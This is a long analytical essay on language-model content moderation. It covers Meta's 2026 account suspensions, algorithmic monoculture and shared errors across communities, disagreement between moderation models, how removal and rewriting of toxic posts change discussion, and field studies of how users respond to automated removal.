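Meta apologized and gave two explanations. That evening a spokesperson blamed very frequent posting, sharing or commenting, but the coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day, according to Legum's *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (2026), the same spokesperson said that security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags. *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension*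 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the reading had risen to about four times its normal rate, in bursts that looked like bot activity.

If the later explanation is right, the system reacted to the account's behavior rather than its content, and a gardening club using the same tool might have lost its account too. The coalition asked Meta to release the enforcement logs and disclose how much AI agents help build or run these systems. An allied group quoted in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) said the coalition's members had received no substantive answer by late October.

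That article concerns Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida. On October 27, Instagram suspended her campaign's page for Latino voters while staff were posting from a rally. The notice cited rules on "account integrity" without naming a post or an action. The page came back an hour later. Two days afterwards, *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page* (McMorris, 2026) reported that Meta hadn't publicly explained the suspension. By November 3, the company had blamed an error in its systems, according to Wallace.

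The Brazilian dispute lasted longer and involved several possible faults. President Lula's campaign complained to the country's electoral court on October 10 that Meta had limited the sharing of some of his posts and favored his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign also cited automatic translations that turned "future prisoner", a jibe at Bolsonaro, into "future president". The Portuguese words for "prisoner" and "president" look alike, so a translation model could confuse them without any political bias. The restrictions are harder to dismiss, because a Brazilian newspaper reported that Meta's staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's.

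The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. It told the court that people would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' ad accounts within two hours. Prosecutors replied that the errors varied by candidate, which they thought undermined Meta's explanation. But two candidates can trigger a faulty system at different rates for reasons unrelated to their views, just as the two sides of the helmet argument can. Bolsonaro's campaign later said Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won the runoff on October 25, and as of early November the court had not decided on a fine.

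The Oversight Board (2026) attributed the trouble with Lula's ad accounts to over-enforcement of fraud policies, a more specific explanation than Meta gave. It also said that Meta's safeguards should have caught the No Kings error, and asked why the coalition wasn't in a program that guarantees important civic groups human review before any severe action.

Legum includes these cases in a series of "errors" affecting critics of Trump, including Albanian protesters against a resort planned by the president's son-in-law. The pattern deserves an explanation, but the list contains only critics, so it can't show whether comparable accounts that support Trump were treated any better.

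It is also unclear whether a language model made any of these mistakes. Meta's explanations and notices point to network security, account integrity and fraud enforcement, all of which can act without a person or model judging an opinion. The company hasn't published enough to confirm that these systems were responsible or to rule out a role for the new models.

It is also unknown how many ordinary users met the same errors. All three accounts belonged to people who could reach journalists, lawyers or a court, and two of the accounts were visible again within about 90 minutes. A local organizer with 200 followers who ran the same Claude tool that Saturday might still be waiting for their account to reappear. The Oversight Board complains that Meta publishes totals, such as how many accounts it has removed, but no measure of how well its election enforcement works.

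## Does one model used everywhere impose one standard?

When each community has its own human moderators, someone whose harmless post is removed from one cycling forum can usually post it in another. If the forums all use the same model, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

Suppose five communities each wrongly reject 5% of the people who try to post. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. If they share one model and use it the same way, the chance is 1 in 20.

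If 100,000 people try to post in all five communities, independent moderators and a shared model would each make about 25,000 wrongful rejections. Independent moderators would spread these over about 22,600 people, most of whom could still post in the other four communities. The shared model would reject the same 5,000 people from all five.

Human moderators aren't fully independent, because they can share prejudices. Suppose the overall error rate is still 5%, but 1 in 100 posters writes in a dialect that each moderator misreads half the time. All five would then reject about 1 person in 3,200, nearly always a dialect speaker. That is a thousand times the rate with independent errors, but still only 1/160 of the rate with the shared model.

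### From hiring to moderation

The theory comes from research on hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, using either their own ranking of the candidates or a shared, more accurate one. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it. This is because the firm that hires second gets only the runner-up if both use the shared ranking, while its own ranking would give it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

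That result concerns the quality of hiring and depends on firms competing for the same people. Forums don't compete this way, since several can accept the same post. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention people being locked out everywhere only as "another common concern". Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that the overall loss is not a grave risk in the kind of market it models.

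Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied the lockout itself. They call it outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. It concerns who gets rejected, not how varied a discussion is. If *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the failure rates of *k* systems, they measure it as

*H* = (share of people whom all *k* systems fail) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ).

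*H* is 1 when the systems' errors are independent. For the five communities that share a model, it is 160,000.

Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on exactly the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. On photographs, failures overlapped less among systems built on a shared model than among systems trained from scratch. On text, failures overlapped most when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. The researchers didn't test policy-as-prompt, which also leaves the model unchanged.

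In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. They concede that a shared algorithm would exclude more people if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but reply that this assumes the number of jobs can change.

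Their main reply doesn't apply to moderation, because a forum has no fixed number of posts to accept. But their point that bias may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes every decision is still relevant. If a shared model misreads the stressed "been" of African American English in hundreds of communities, a single correction could help in all of them.

Wisniak (2025) makes the human-rights version of the argument in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). She argues that most platforms adapt a few companies' language models instead of building their own, so choices made in training carry over to every platform that uses the model. Her example is the labeling of Palestine-related posts as terrorist content. Unless each platform corrects that bias, she writes, it will silence pro-Palestinian users on all of them.

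The mechanism is plausible, but the example doesn't demonstrate it. One source Wisniak cites, an Oversight Board opinion on the word "shaheed", concerns Meta's policy, not an error that spread between companies through a shared model. In the chapter on discrimination, she accepts that language models may do better than current moderation, partly because human moderators are inconsistent.

### Seven systems that disagree

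Fasching and Lelkes (2025) found in *Model-Dependent Moderation* that models often disagree with each other, though they would have to agree to set one standard for everyone. They built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with hostile, neutral or positive phrases, such as "All [group] are great people". Many of the hostile sentences also included a call to action. Using the same phrases for every group let them see how each model's score changed with the target.

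The researchers tested four general language models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective API. Each system gave a hate speech score from 0 to 1, or one that the researchers converted to that scale.

| Sentences | A high average score | A low average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, about "woke people" | Mistral endpoint, 0.94 | OpenAI endpoint, 0.42 |
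| Hostile, about Christians | Mistral endpoint, 0.97 | GPT-4o and Perspective, 0.59 |
| Positive, with anti-Black slurs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.86 to 1.00 | OpenAI endpoint, 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Positive, about alt-right members | Mistral endpoint, 0.96 | GPT-4o, 0.00 |

The scores for hostile sentences are hard to compare, because 0.6 from one system may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. But the gaps for positive sentences are large enough to change whether a sentence is flagged. OpenAI's endpoint appeared to flag anything above 0.40, and Mistral's anything above about 0.63.

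Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, while Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Mistral's endpoint averaged above 0.1 even for praise of blind people and Republicans.

These tests exaggerate how much communities would differ in practice. The sentences are artificial, many mention slurs or extremist groups, and the general models were prompted to rate hate speech without a definition of it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models the same detailed policy and real posts from the social network Bluesky, and the models usually chose the same label. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78 (where 1 is perfect) on posts that Bluesky had moderated, and higher agreement on the others. A common disagreement was over posts that Gemma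 4 labeled rude and Qwen3.5 labeled safe.

The models made different numbers of mistakes even when they applied the same policy. Of 1,000 random posts, human reviewers judged 27 to be violations. The published precision and detection rates imply that Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 15 of the other 973 and GPT-5.6 about 35.

### Agreement can hide shared mistakes

High agreement between two models doesn't show that they fail the same people. Under the simplest definition of independence in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026), two models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ agree on a share *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) of items. Two models that are each right 95% of the time would therefore agree on 90.5% of posts even if their errors were unrelated. Jo points out that any finding of "too much" agreement depends on this baseline and on which models and items the researcher compares. For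 example, models will disagree more on sentences full of slurs than on a random sample of Bluesky posts.

Forecasting studies measure shared errors more directly. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors are also correlated across vendors, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But surprising events lead independent forecasters to make the same errors too, so these figures probably overstate how much moderation errors would overlap.

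### Equally accurate models, different victims

Two models can make different mistakes even if developers build them the same way. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of its training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a leading public model. On 34% of test texts, at least two of the 35 gave opposite results. For 16 versions of a second classifier, the figure was 24%.

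Those percentages depend partly on how many versions the researchers compared, because a text counts if even one version classifies it differently. On average, two versions of the first classifier disagreed on 8.3% of texts, and two versions of the second disagreed on 6.9%. Human annotators had agreed unanimously on some of these texts. The classifiers were small, older models, and most of the test sets were deliberately difficult. The public model that Gomez and colleagues used as a reference was right only 58% to 68% of the time on three of the four main test sets. A current language model might therefore be less arbitrary on ordinary posts.

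If an equally good model would have kept a removed post, the person who wrote it can't be given a good reason for the removal. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who decides a case by flipping a coin. But the same randomness would reduce lockouts if each community had its own version of the model. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel, who co-wrote *Picking on the Same Person*, favors having each firm randomize some of its decisions. Separate random decisions by five communities would still be unfair, but in a different way from one random decision that binds all five.

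Communities that rent a model normally get the same version, with the same arbitrary quirks from training. Building varied models may take extra work. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that models can in theory be diverse and equally accurate, but that standard training often fails to produce such models.

### A purchase that users never see

The disagreement between vendors is good evidence against a single standard for the whole internet, but it also means that a member's treatment can depend on which model an operator bought. Two forums can have identical rules, and a lesbian who posts about a "dyke ride" may not know that one of them uses a model that is much stricter about slurs. If the operator changes vendors, different people may lose their posts even though the rules haven't changed.

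Communities that use the same vendor can share its errors. Those that turn on Reddit's Rules Hub all use a system that Reddit supplies, so they have less variety than forums that choose their own models. But a vendor can offer several models that behave differently. In tests by Dai and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 most often refused text about political figures, while its GPT-5 most often refused text about abortion.

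A platform can use an outside vendor for only part of its moderation, as Bluesky does. Majumdar and colleagues report that the vendor, Hive, automates six of the network's nine main labels, covering sexual content, graphic media and self-harm. People assign the other three, for rudeness, intolerance and threats, where misreading a dialect or slur would matter most.

### Can separate prompts restore variety?

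Communities can give the same model different rules, which should make its decisions more varied, but rewording the same question has little effect. Fasching and Lelkes tested ten prompts for rating hate speech on 1,000 sentences. Each general model's ratings were very consistent across the prompts (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9), but different models disagreed substantially.

Adding substance to the policy has a larger effect. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to a bare list of labels, models flagged roughly half as many random posts. Yet they also report that 95–96% of each model's verdicts stayed the same as the level of detail changed. Both can be true because most posts are never close to being flagged. If flags fall from 8 posts in 100 to 4, the other 96 verdicts may not change. But for the few people whose posts are near the line, the wording of the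 policy can determine whether a post is flagged.

Telling a model to take a political side can change even more verdicts. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, each model played several political characters. At least two of a model's characters disagreed on 41–48% of items in one dataset and 84–96% in another, depending on the model. These figures rise with the number of characters.

Guard models may not respond to local rules at all. Llama Guard did much worse on random Bluesky posts than the general model it was built on (an F1 of 0.14 against 0.44), and Majumdar and colleagues couldn't close the gap by giving it Bluesky's full policy. Communities that rely on such a model may get much the same standard whatever rules they write.

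General models use local rules to some extent. Alipour and colleagues found that a model matched human decisions better on topics specific to one subreddit, possibly because the prompt included the subreddit's description and rules. But in PluRule, GPT-5.2 was better at judging civility than at judging most local rules, so a model may not apply a rule well even when it is written down.

A prompt can probably change which rule a model applies more easily than how the model understands a sentence. The same model can enforce a ban on sales posts in one cycling community and allow them in another. But if it mistakes the stressed "been" for hostility, it may remove the same harmless post under five differently worded bans on insults. Explaining the language in the prompt is not a reliable fix, since definitions of reclaimed slurs helped some models and made others worse. Wisniak recommends that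 platforms use several language models. If the models misread different people, this would spread the errors across more people.

### Measuring shared errors

No published study seems to have measured how often live communities that use the same model wrongly reject the same people. Researchers could measure this by collecting harmless posts that several communities' rules allow, including many by dialect speakers and others who write in unusual ways. They would then run every post through each community's actual model, prompt and threshold, and calculate *H* from the wrongful flags.

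Starting with pairs of communities would be easiest. If two communities each wrongly flag 5% of the same 10,000 harmless posts, they should have about 25 flagged posts in common if their errors are independent, and 500 if their errors are identical. An overlap of 250 would give an *H* of 10. With five communities and independent errors, the expected overlap is far below one post, so a single post wrongly flagged by all five would produce a very large *H*.

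The same posts should also go to pairs of human moderators from different communities. Some posts are easy for anyone to misread, so *H* would probably be above 1 for people too. If the human moderators had the same 5% error rate, both members of a pair might wrongly flag 100 of the same posts on average. In that case, the shared model would account for about 150 of the 250 shared mistakes, and separate moderators would have shared the other 100 anyway.

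Researchers should then repeat the count by author, using several posts from each person. An overlap of 250 posts could mean that 250 people each lost one post, or that ten people lost 25 each. Averages for whole groups could miss the second case. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, shared failures were much clearer for individuals than for racial groups.

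## Does removing flagged posts narrow what is said?

Removing a post affects readers as well as its author. Suppose a cycling community gets 1,000 posts in a month, 100 about dangerous drivers and the rest about bikes. Members get angrier about drivers than about bikes, so when a moderation model removes 30 posts for insults, 25 of them are about drivers. Posts about drivers then make up 75 of the remaining 970, or 7.7%, down from 10%. Removing 30 posts at random would have left their share at about 10%.

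All 30 posts may have broken the rule, so a discussion can narrow even if the model makes no mistakes. Wrongful removals narrow it further if they mostly affect unusual posts. If they affected posts at random, there would be less discussion, but the mix of posts would stay much the same.

In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) measured this effect on 5 million tweets about US politics. They deleted the most toxic tweets and calculated how much the remaining tweets differed from the full set.

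### How to measure the change

Counting posts per topic, as in the cycling example, requires choosing the topics first. Habibi and colleagues used text embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model produces for a piece of text. The numbers work like coordinates, and texts with similar meanings get similar ones. Two tweets about gun control should therefore be closer to each other than to a tweet about farm subsidies.

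The 5 million tweets form a cloud of points. Deleting some of them can move the center of the cloud, change how spread out it is, or both. The Bhattacharyya distance combines these changes in one number, which is zero if the two clouds have the same distribution and grows as they overlap less. For a single coordinate whose values follow a bell curve, the distance is

*D* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (4(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)) + ½ ln[(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / (2*s*₁*s*₂)],

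where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the means before and after removal, *s*₁² and *s*₂² are the variances, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose removal moves the mean from 0 to 0.1 and reduces the variance from 1 to 0.9. The first term is 0.01/7.6, or about 0.0013. The second is about 0.0007, so the distance is about 0.002.

The first term measures how far the average post has moved, and the second measures the change in spread. The second term is the same whether the variance falls from 1 to 0.9 or rises from 0.9 to 1. Comparing the variances themselves shows whether variety was lost or added.

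With several hundred coordinates, the calculation also accounts for how the coordinates vary together. In March 2026, Habibi and colleagues published a revision in which the formula lacks the logarithm. This looks like a misprint, because without the logarithm two identical sets of posts would have a distance above zero.

### Five million political tweets

Deleting every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.8 removed about 3% of the dataset. To interpret the resulting change in content, Habibi and colleagues compared it with the effect of deleting whole topics. They had sorted the tweets into 67 topics, and deleting the toxic tweets distorted the content about as much as deleting four of those topics. This comparison describes the size of the overall change and doesn't imply that any topic disappeared.

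The change was about 20% of the maximum possible distortion. Deleting tweets at random had no comparable effect, so having fewer tweets can't explain the change. The finding held for other embedding models, toxicity measures and samples of tweets.

About 96% of the distance came from the second term. The average tweet had hardly moved, but the variance had fallen, so the deleted tweets tended to be farther from the average than the ones that stayed. Some of the 96% may not be lost variety, though, because in many dimensions the second term also reflects changes in how the coordinates vary together.

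This is some of the best evidence that filtering by toxicity narrows a discussion, but it doesn't show that the filter removed dissenting views more often than others. Embeddings capture a text's topic well but are often worse at capturing which side it takes. Two polite posts on opposite sides of a debate about helmet laws may have very similar coordinates, so the distance might be small even if a model removed every post against compulsory helmets.

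The study also includes no estimate of how many deleted tweets were legitimate. Many were probably plain abuse, and a community might gladly accept less variety to be rid of them. Even so, the dilemma in the study's title remains, because a tweet can contain both an insult and a point about policy, and deleting it removes both.

### Was it only the rude wording?

Differences in wording alone could explain these results. Embeddings respond to wording as well as subject matter, so a set of tweets without swearing and insults would look different even if it covered the same topics in the same proportions. In that case, removing toxic tweets would have removed little besides toxicity.

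Habibi and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one test, they replaced the toxic tweets with versions that a language model had rewritten in less toxic language. If the loss of rude wording had caused the distortion, this should have distorted the dataset about as much as deleting the tweets did. It caused less distortion, so much of the effect of deletion must have come from losing what the tweets were about.

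In the other test, they removed toxicity from the embeddings and measured the effect of deletion again. The distortion persisted, which again suggests that deletion changed the mix of subjects. This test would be weak evidence on its own, because the procedure may not remove every trace of rude wording. But the two methods could fail for different reasons, and their results agree.

### Rewriting a post instead of removing it

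The rewriting test also suggests that instead of deleting a toxic post, a platform could publish a less toxic version that keeps its argument in the discussion. Habibi and colleagues found that rewriting reduced toxicity with less distortion than removal. Rewriting distorted tweets about racism and the police the most, and anger is often part of what people are trying to say about those subjects.

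The similarity between the rewritten tweets and the originals was 0.97, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The paper gives no figure for unrelated tweets to compare this with. If two random tweets about US politics scored 0.9 with the same embedding model, 0.97 would be much less impressive than if they scored 0.2.

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), a study of longer texts, does include such a baseline. Three models rewrote 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of speech. The average similarity between original and rewrite was 0.90 for GPT-5.4, 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. The models clearly kept most of the meaning. These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.97 for tweets, partly because text length affects similarity scores.

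The main objection to rewriting is that it keeps the subject but replaces the author's voice. A model might turn "You absolute criminal. That chain deserves a funeral" into "That chain is badly worn and should be replaced." The new version gives the same advice but loses the joke and the evidence that the two people are friends. A "dyke ride" might become a "bike ride for lesbians", which keeps the invitation but drops the reclaimed word.

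Van Nuenen measured this loss with 13 features of style. When prompted to improve a story without changing its meaning, all three models changed all 13 features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas increased by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Phrases such as "looking back" became more common and words such as "because" rarer.

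The stories also became more alike. Across 58 measures of style, Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 78%, Gemini's on 74% and GPT-5.4's on 60%. Van Nuenen then tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Random guessing would have matched 0.3%.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of their changes by 32%. They added less embellishment but still tended to remove first-person pronouns and common function words. According to van Nuenen's summary of earlier work on AI revision, models asked for only minimal or grammar edits can still change a text's meaning and make it more formal and impersonal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares such edits by three models with human edits.

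Contractions fell sharply in the speech-like transcripts but hardly at all in recollections that were already fairly formal. The study didn't cover dialect, but if people write the way they talk, as many dialect speakers do online, a rewriting tool may well change their posts more than other people's.

Nobody asked these models to remove toxicity, and an instruction to do only that might produce lighter edits. A platform would also rewrite only the posts it flagged, so if it flagged 3% of posts, the style of the whole discussion would change little. The harm would fall on the people whose posts the system flags. If it wrongly flags African American English more often than other English, it would also standardize that dialect more often.

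Rewriting can also hide who is speaking. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that classifiers became worse at inferring people's personal traits from their writing after a language model had rewritten it, because the rewriting had weakened the linguistic clues. This could be good for privacy, but readers need some of those clues to judge whether a slur is friendly or hostile.

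*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition to rewrite toxic sentences, similarly warns that excessive use of rewriting tools may look like censorship and could strip a message of its purpose. If a post is meant to express contempt for a politician, rewriting it in neutral language changes its meaning.

Some posts can't be rewritten. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to rewrite toxic texts because it refused fewer of them than GPT-4o did in early tests. It still refused some, even after a second attempt with a more detailed prompt, and other texts had no non-toxic version with the same meaning. Newer models may refuse less often, but if a post is only an insult, they can't remove the insult and keep the meaning. A platform would still have to decide whether to remove those posts.

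### Who should control the rewrite?

A platform that rewrites someone's post and publishes it under their name without asking attributes words to them that they didn't choose. Many people would prefer removal, which at least leaves them free to say it again in their own way. The platform could instead suggest a rewrite and let the author edit it before it appears.

However, editing doesn't fully restore the author's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited a language model's drafts to sound more like their own writing. The edited text showed some of their own style but was still closer to the model's style than to that of their unaided writing. Authors who start from their own post may keep more of their style, since they have their original text to work from as well as the model's version.

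Readers could also control the changes. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2025) describes DIY-MOD, a browser extension that alters posts only for the person who requests it. A user describes what they want to avoid, and the tool blurs or rewrites the matching text or changes part of an image. For example, someone recovering from an eating disorder can see a photo of friends at dinner with the food obscured. A marker shows that the tool has changed something.

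Altering a post for some readers leaves the original visible to everyone else, so it removes nothing from the public discussion. In two user studies, participants felt safer and more in control, and could take part in communities they had previously avoided. Altering posts may let them see a wider range of speech, because their alternative was to block whole accounts.

A filter can still narrow what one person reads. One of the 12 people interviewed before the tool was built, a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder, found any political content distressing. Filtering it out would remove an entire area of public life from the veteran's feed, though by the veteran's own choice. Such a filter also does little for someone who worries that other people are reading abuse about them, and it can't replace removing illegal material.

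### From simulated removal to live platforms

Habibi and colleagues removed tweets from a dataset rather than from Twitter, so the people who posted them were not notified and readers saw no change. The result therefore covers only the direct effect of deletion, before people react by leaving, choosing safer words or arguing about the moderators.

The tweets had also already passed Twitter's own moderation. Anything the company removed before the researchers collected the data was missing from both the "before" and the "after" sets, so the distance leaves out any distortion those removals caused. It measures only what stricter moderation would have added.

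Most of the simulated removals used toxicity classifiers. A language model moderator applying a community's own rules would remove a different set of posts. It might keep an angry but substantive argument about policing that a classifier scores above 0.8, which would reduce the distortion. Or it might remove polite posts for being off topic or lacking a source, and the effect would then depend on the subjects of those posts. This study doesn't predict how much such a moderator would distort discussion, but researchers could apply the same distance measure to the posts that a community's actual model removes.

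Evidence from a real removal law is more reassuring. Germany's NetzDG required large social networks to remove clearly illegal posts quickly. Bocconi University's *Moderating without censuring* describes a study that found less hate speech and fewer hate crimes under the law, and no major disruption of political discourse. It adds that the long-term effects on self-censorship still need investigation.

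The German finding is consistent with the simulation. NetzDG covered illegal content, whereas a toxicity threshold also catches a lot of rude but legal speech. A change in the distribution of tweets can also be measurable without being a "major disruption". Together, the two results suggest that the loss of variety depends heavily on how much a platform removes beyond the clearest cases.

### Posts that disappear with a banned user

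Deleting a post removes only that post from a dataset, but banning its author also removes everything they would have written later and the replies it would have received. Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, estimated these losses with a simulated social network in which a language model played all the users.

The simulation had 30 characters with different ages, politics and personalities. They wrote posts about neutral subjects such as food and contentious ones such as abortion, and replied to each other. Each simulation ran twice, with and without moderation, so the researchers could see which posts were missing from the moderated version. A post counted as toxic if Perspective API scored it above 0.6.

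Under the strictest policy, which banned users after their second toxic post, 45% of all content disappeared. The loss was 32% when the ban came after the third, 16% after the fifth and 4% after the ninth.

The strictest ban cut total toxicity by roughly half, but it cut the amount of content by almost as much, so the average remaining post was only a little less toxic than before.

Many of the missing posts were harmless. Fidone and colleagues write that the 45% "includes a fraction of 0.27" of posts below the toxicity threshold, which could mean 27% of all posts or 27% of the missing ones. The first reading fits their other results better. They report that the ban did barely better than chance at separating toxic from harmless posts, with an average success rate of 55% across the two kinds. That rate implies that about 35% of all the simulated posts were toxic under the first reading, which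 is high but more believable than the roughly 68% implied by the second.

If the first reading is right, 60% of the missing posts were harmless. The ban removed about half of all toxic posts and about two-fifths of all harmless ones. The harmless posts were missing because their author had been banned or the post they would have answered didn't exist. The system never received them, so their loss didn't depend on a classifier misjudging them.

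Warnings avoided this loss. When the simulated moderator sent each offender a message written for that character, no content disappeared, and total toxicity fell by 8–11% in four of the five simulations but not in the fifth.

The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to a real community. The simulation had only 30 users, so each ban silenced a large part of the network, and the researchers had deliberately included unusual personalities. The simulation also discarded a reply if the post it answered was missing, whereas a real person would often reply to something else or start a new thread. About 7% of the simulated posts and comments were repetitive text that didn't resemble social media. The mechanism is still realistic. If a cycling forum bans its angriest opponent of compulsory helmets after two insults, it also loses that member's future posts about chain wear, and perhaps the replies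 to them.

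## Do people write more alike when enforcement is automated?

Removing a post changes a discussion immediately, but it can also change what people write next. Suppose a member of the cycling community writes a sarcastic post against compulsory helmets, and the moderation model removes it. The member could respond in at least five ways:

| Response | What the member does | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|
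| Comply | Makes the same argument without the sarcasm | The opinion stays, but posts become more alike in style |
| Soften | Writes that helmet laws "may have some downsides" | Public opinions look closer together than private ones |
| Fall silent | Posts only about chains and gears | The community loses a dissenting view on helmets |
| Leave | Stops posting altogether | It loses that view and everything else the member would have written |
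| Use code | Complains about "foam hats" | The opinion stays and vocabulary grows, but newcomers may not follow |

The model might have fewer of this member's posts to remove after any of these responses, so a fall in removals isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

Compliance is more worrying after a wrongful removal. Since the post broke no rule, its writer has to guess why it was removed. A speaker of African American English might decide that "I been told you" was the problem and switch to standard English. If others did the same, the community's writing would become more uniform even if the model never made another mistake.

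Coded language has appeared on live platforms. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) describes how, after Instagram banned 17 tags that promoted eating disorders, users invented variants of the tags and used them more often than the originals, with more harmful content.

### Comments on either side of a threshold

The best field evidence on automated removal comes from *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), which studied 412 million public Facebook comments that US adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments from readers' default view if they scored above one threshold, and deleted them and warned their authors if they scored above a higher one.

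The researchers compared comments that scored just above the deletion threshold with those just below it. Comparing everyone who lost a comment with everyone who didn't would be misleading, because the first group was probably angrier to begin with. If the threshold were 0.90, comments at 0.899 and 0.901 would be nearly identical, and so, on average, would the people who wrote them. But Facebook would be much more likely to delete the second comment, so any sudden change in later behavior at 0.90 should be an effect of deletion.

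The threshold didn't decide every case. Users' reports could lead Facebook to delete a comment below it, and other systems could spare one above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in behavior by the change in the share of comments deleted:

effect of deletion = (*Y*ₐ − *Y*ᵦ) / (*D*ₐ − *D*ᵦ),

where *Y* is the average number of later violations, *D* is the share of comments deleted, and *a* and *β* mean just above and just below the threshold. Suppose Facebook deletes 70% of comments just above it and 20% just below, and the authors average 0.20 and 0.25 later violations. The effect is −0.05/0.5, so each deletion prevents 0.1 violations.

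In the real data, people with no recent violations posted 4.6 fewer comments in the week after a deletion, a drop of about a third from the average of 13 among those just below the threshold. Facebook also hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of their later comments, a drop of about half from an average of 0.23. Much of the early improvement therefore came from people commenting less.

Over 28 days, violations stayed lower, but the estimated reduction in comments shrank to 2.0 and was no longer statistically significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking rules but not from commenting. The figures fit that conclusion, but the 28-day estimate for comments is compatible with anything from 10 fewer to 6 more.

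Deleting a comment also affected other people in threads that had no more than 20 comments at the time. They went on to write 7.4 fewer comments, and Facebook acted against 0.88 fewer of their comments. Deletion had no clear effect on others in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no clear effect on anyone.

The study didn't measure whether people wrote more alike. It also counted only violations that Facebook acted on, so someone who learned to phrase threats in ways the system missed would look the same as someone who stopped making them. The classifier covered a single policy and was not a language model moderator. The researchers didn't separate mistaken deletions from correct ones, although someone whose threat is deleted may well react differently from someone whose harmless joke is deleted.

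### Removals and explanations on Reddit

Removals by human moderators had a similar short-term effect in r/ChangeMyView. In about 40% of cases, the moderators took more than two hours to remove a comment, so some commenters kept posting before the removal. Srinivasan and colleagues compared each commenter's last comment before the removal with the first one after it. Because people may calm down on their own, they made the same comparison for similar commenters whose removals came slightly later.

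Having a comment removed made a person's next comment less likely to break a rule. Swearing also fell over time, but the researchers found no evidence that removal caused this. People who had a comment removed left the community somewhat more often than other members, even after accounting for how active they had been. This method works only when moderators are slow, because if a model removes a comment within seconds, nobody has time to post again before the removal.

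Explaining removals may make people less likely to stop posting. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed Reddit users and found that those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) describes another study in which people who received explanations tended to improve their later posts. Reddit's new automatic notices don't give a reason, so they may be less helpful to people who want to comply.

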